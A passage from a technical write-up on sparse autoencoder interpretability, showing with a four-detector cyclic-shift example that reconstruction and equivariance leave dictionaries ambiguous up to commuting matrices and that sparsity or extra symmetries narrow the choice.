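A different freedom comes from coordinate changes B that satisfy BM = MB, which leave M unchanged because BMB⁻¹ = M. Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, prove a general version for hidden quantities that change by a known rule. If an encoder and decoder reproduce the observations perfectly, the rule determines the hidden quantities only up to invertible functions that commute with it.

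For the cyclic shift, these are the equivariant weight matrices with four free numbers. One example is

```
                   1    0    0    0.5
B   =  I + M/2  =  0.5  1    0    0
                   0    0.5  1    0
                   0    0    0.5  1
```

In an ordinary dictionary with one latent for each of the four detectors, D is the identity and the code z equals the activations. We can replace D with B and z with B⁻¹z. Both dictionaries rebuild every activation vector exactly, and in both a quarter turn shifts the code by one place, so we can't use reconstruction or equivariance to choose between them.

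Sparsity can decide between the two dictionaries. A horizon of strength 3 has the code (3, 0, 0, 0) in the original dictionary and (3.2, −1.6, 0.8, −0.4) in dictionary B, which uses all four latents and needs negative values. If each edge also excited the next detector half as strongly, the same horizon would produce (3, 1.5, 0, 0). Dictionary B would then need only one latent, and the original would need two. The symmetry is the same in both cases, so the choice depends on the data and the sparsity rule.

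In the example, this and the result of Yao and colleagues leave only the signed permutations that commute with M, which are the four rotations I, M, M² and M³ and their negatives. If the latents can't be negative, only the four rotations remain, and these correspond to the four ways of turning all the canonical pictures together.

Using more transformations also reduces the ambiguity. Ahuja and colleagues prove that with several known rules, the only ambiguity left is a function that commutes with all of them. A left-to-right flip swaps the right and left detectors. Matrices that commute with both the flip and the quarter turn have three free numbers instead of four. B is not one of these matrices, because it tilts the horizon's direction towards the right detector but not the left.

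A rotation should leave the latents of an equivariant SAE unchanged, so their transformation rule is the identity. Because every invertible matrix commutes with the identity, symmetry does not limit how these latents mix. M moves h + p to its correct rotated version just as it moves p, so even with a perfect M and perfectly invariant latents, an equivariant SAE could still learn "horizon with a pole" instead of "pole".
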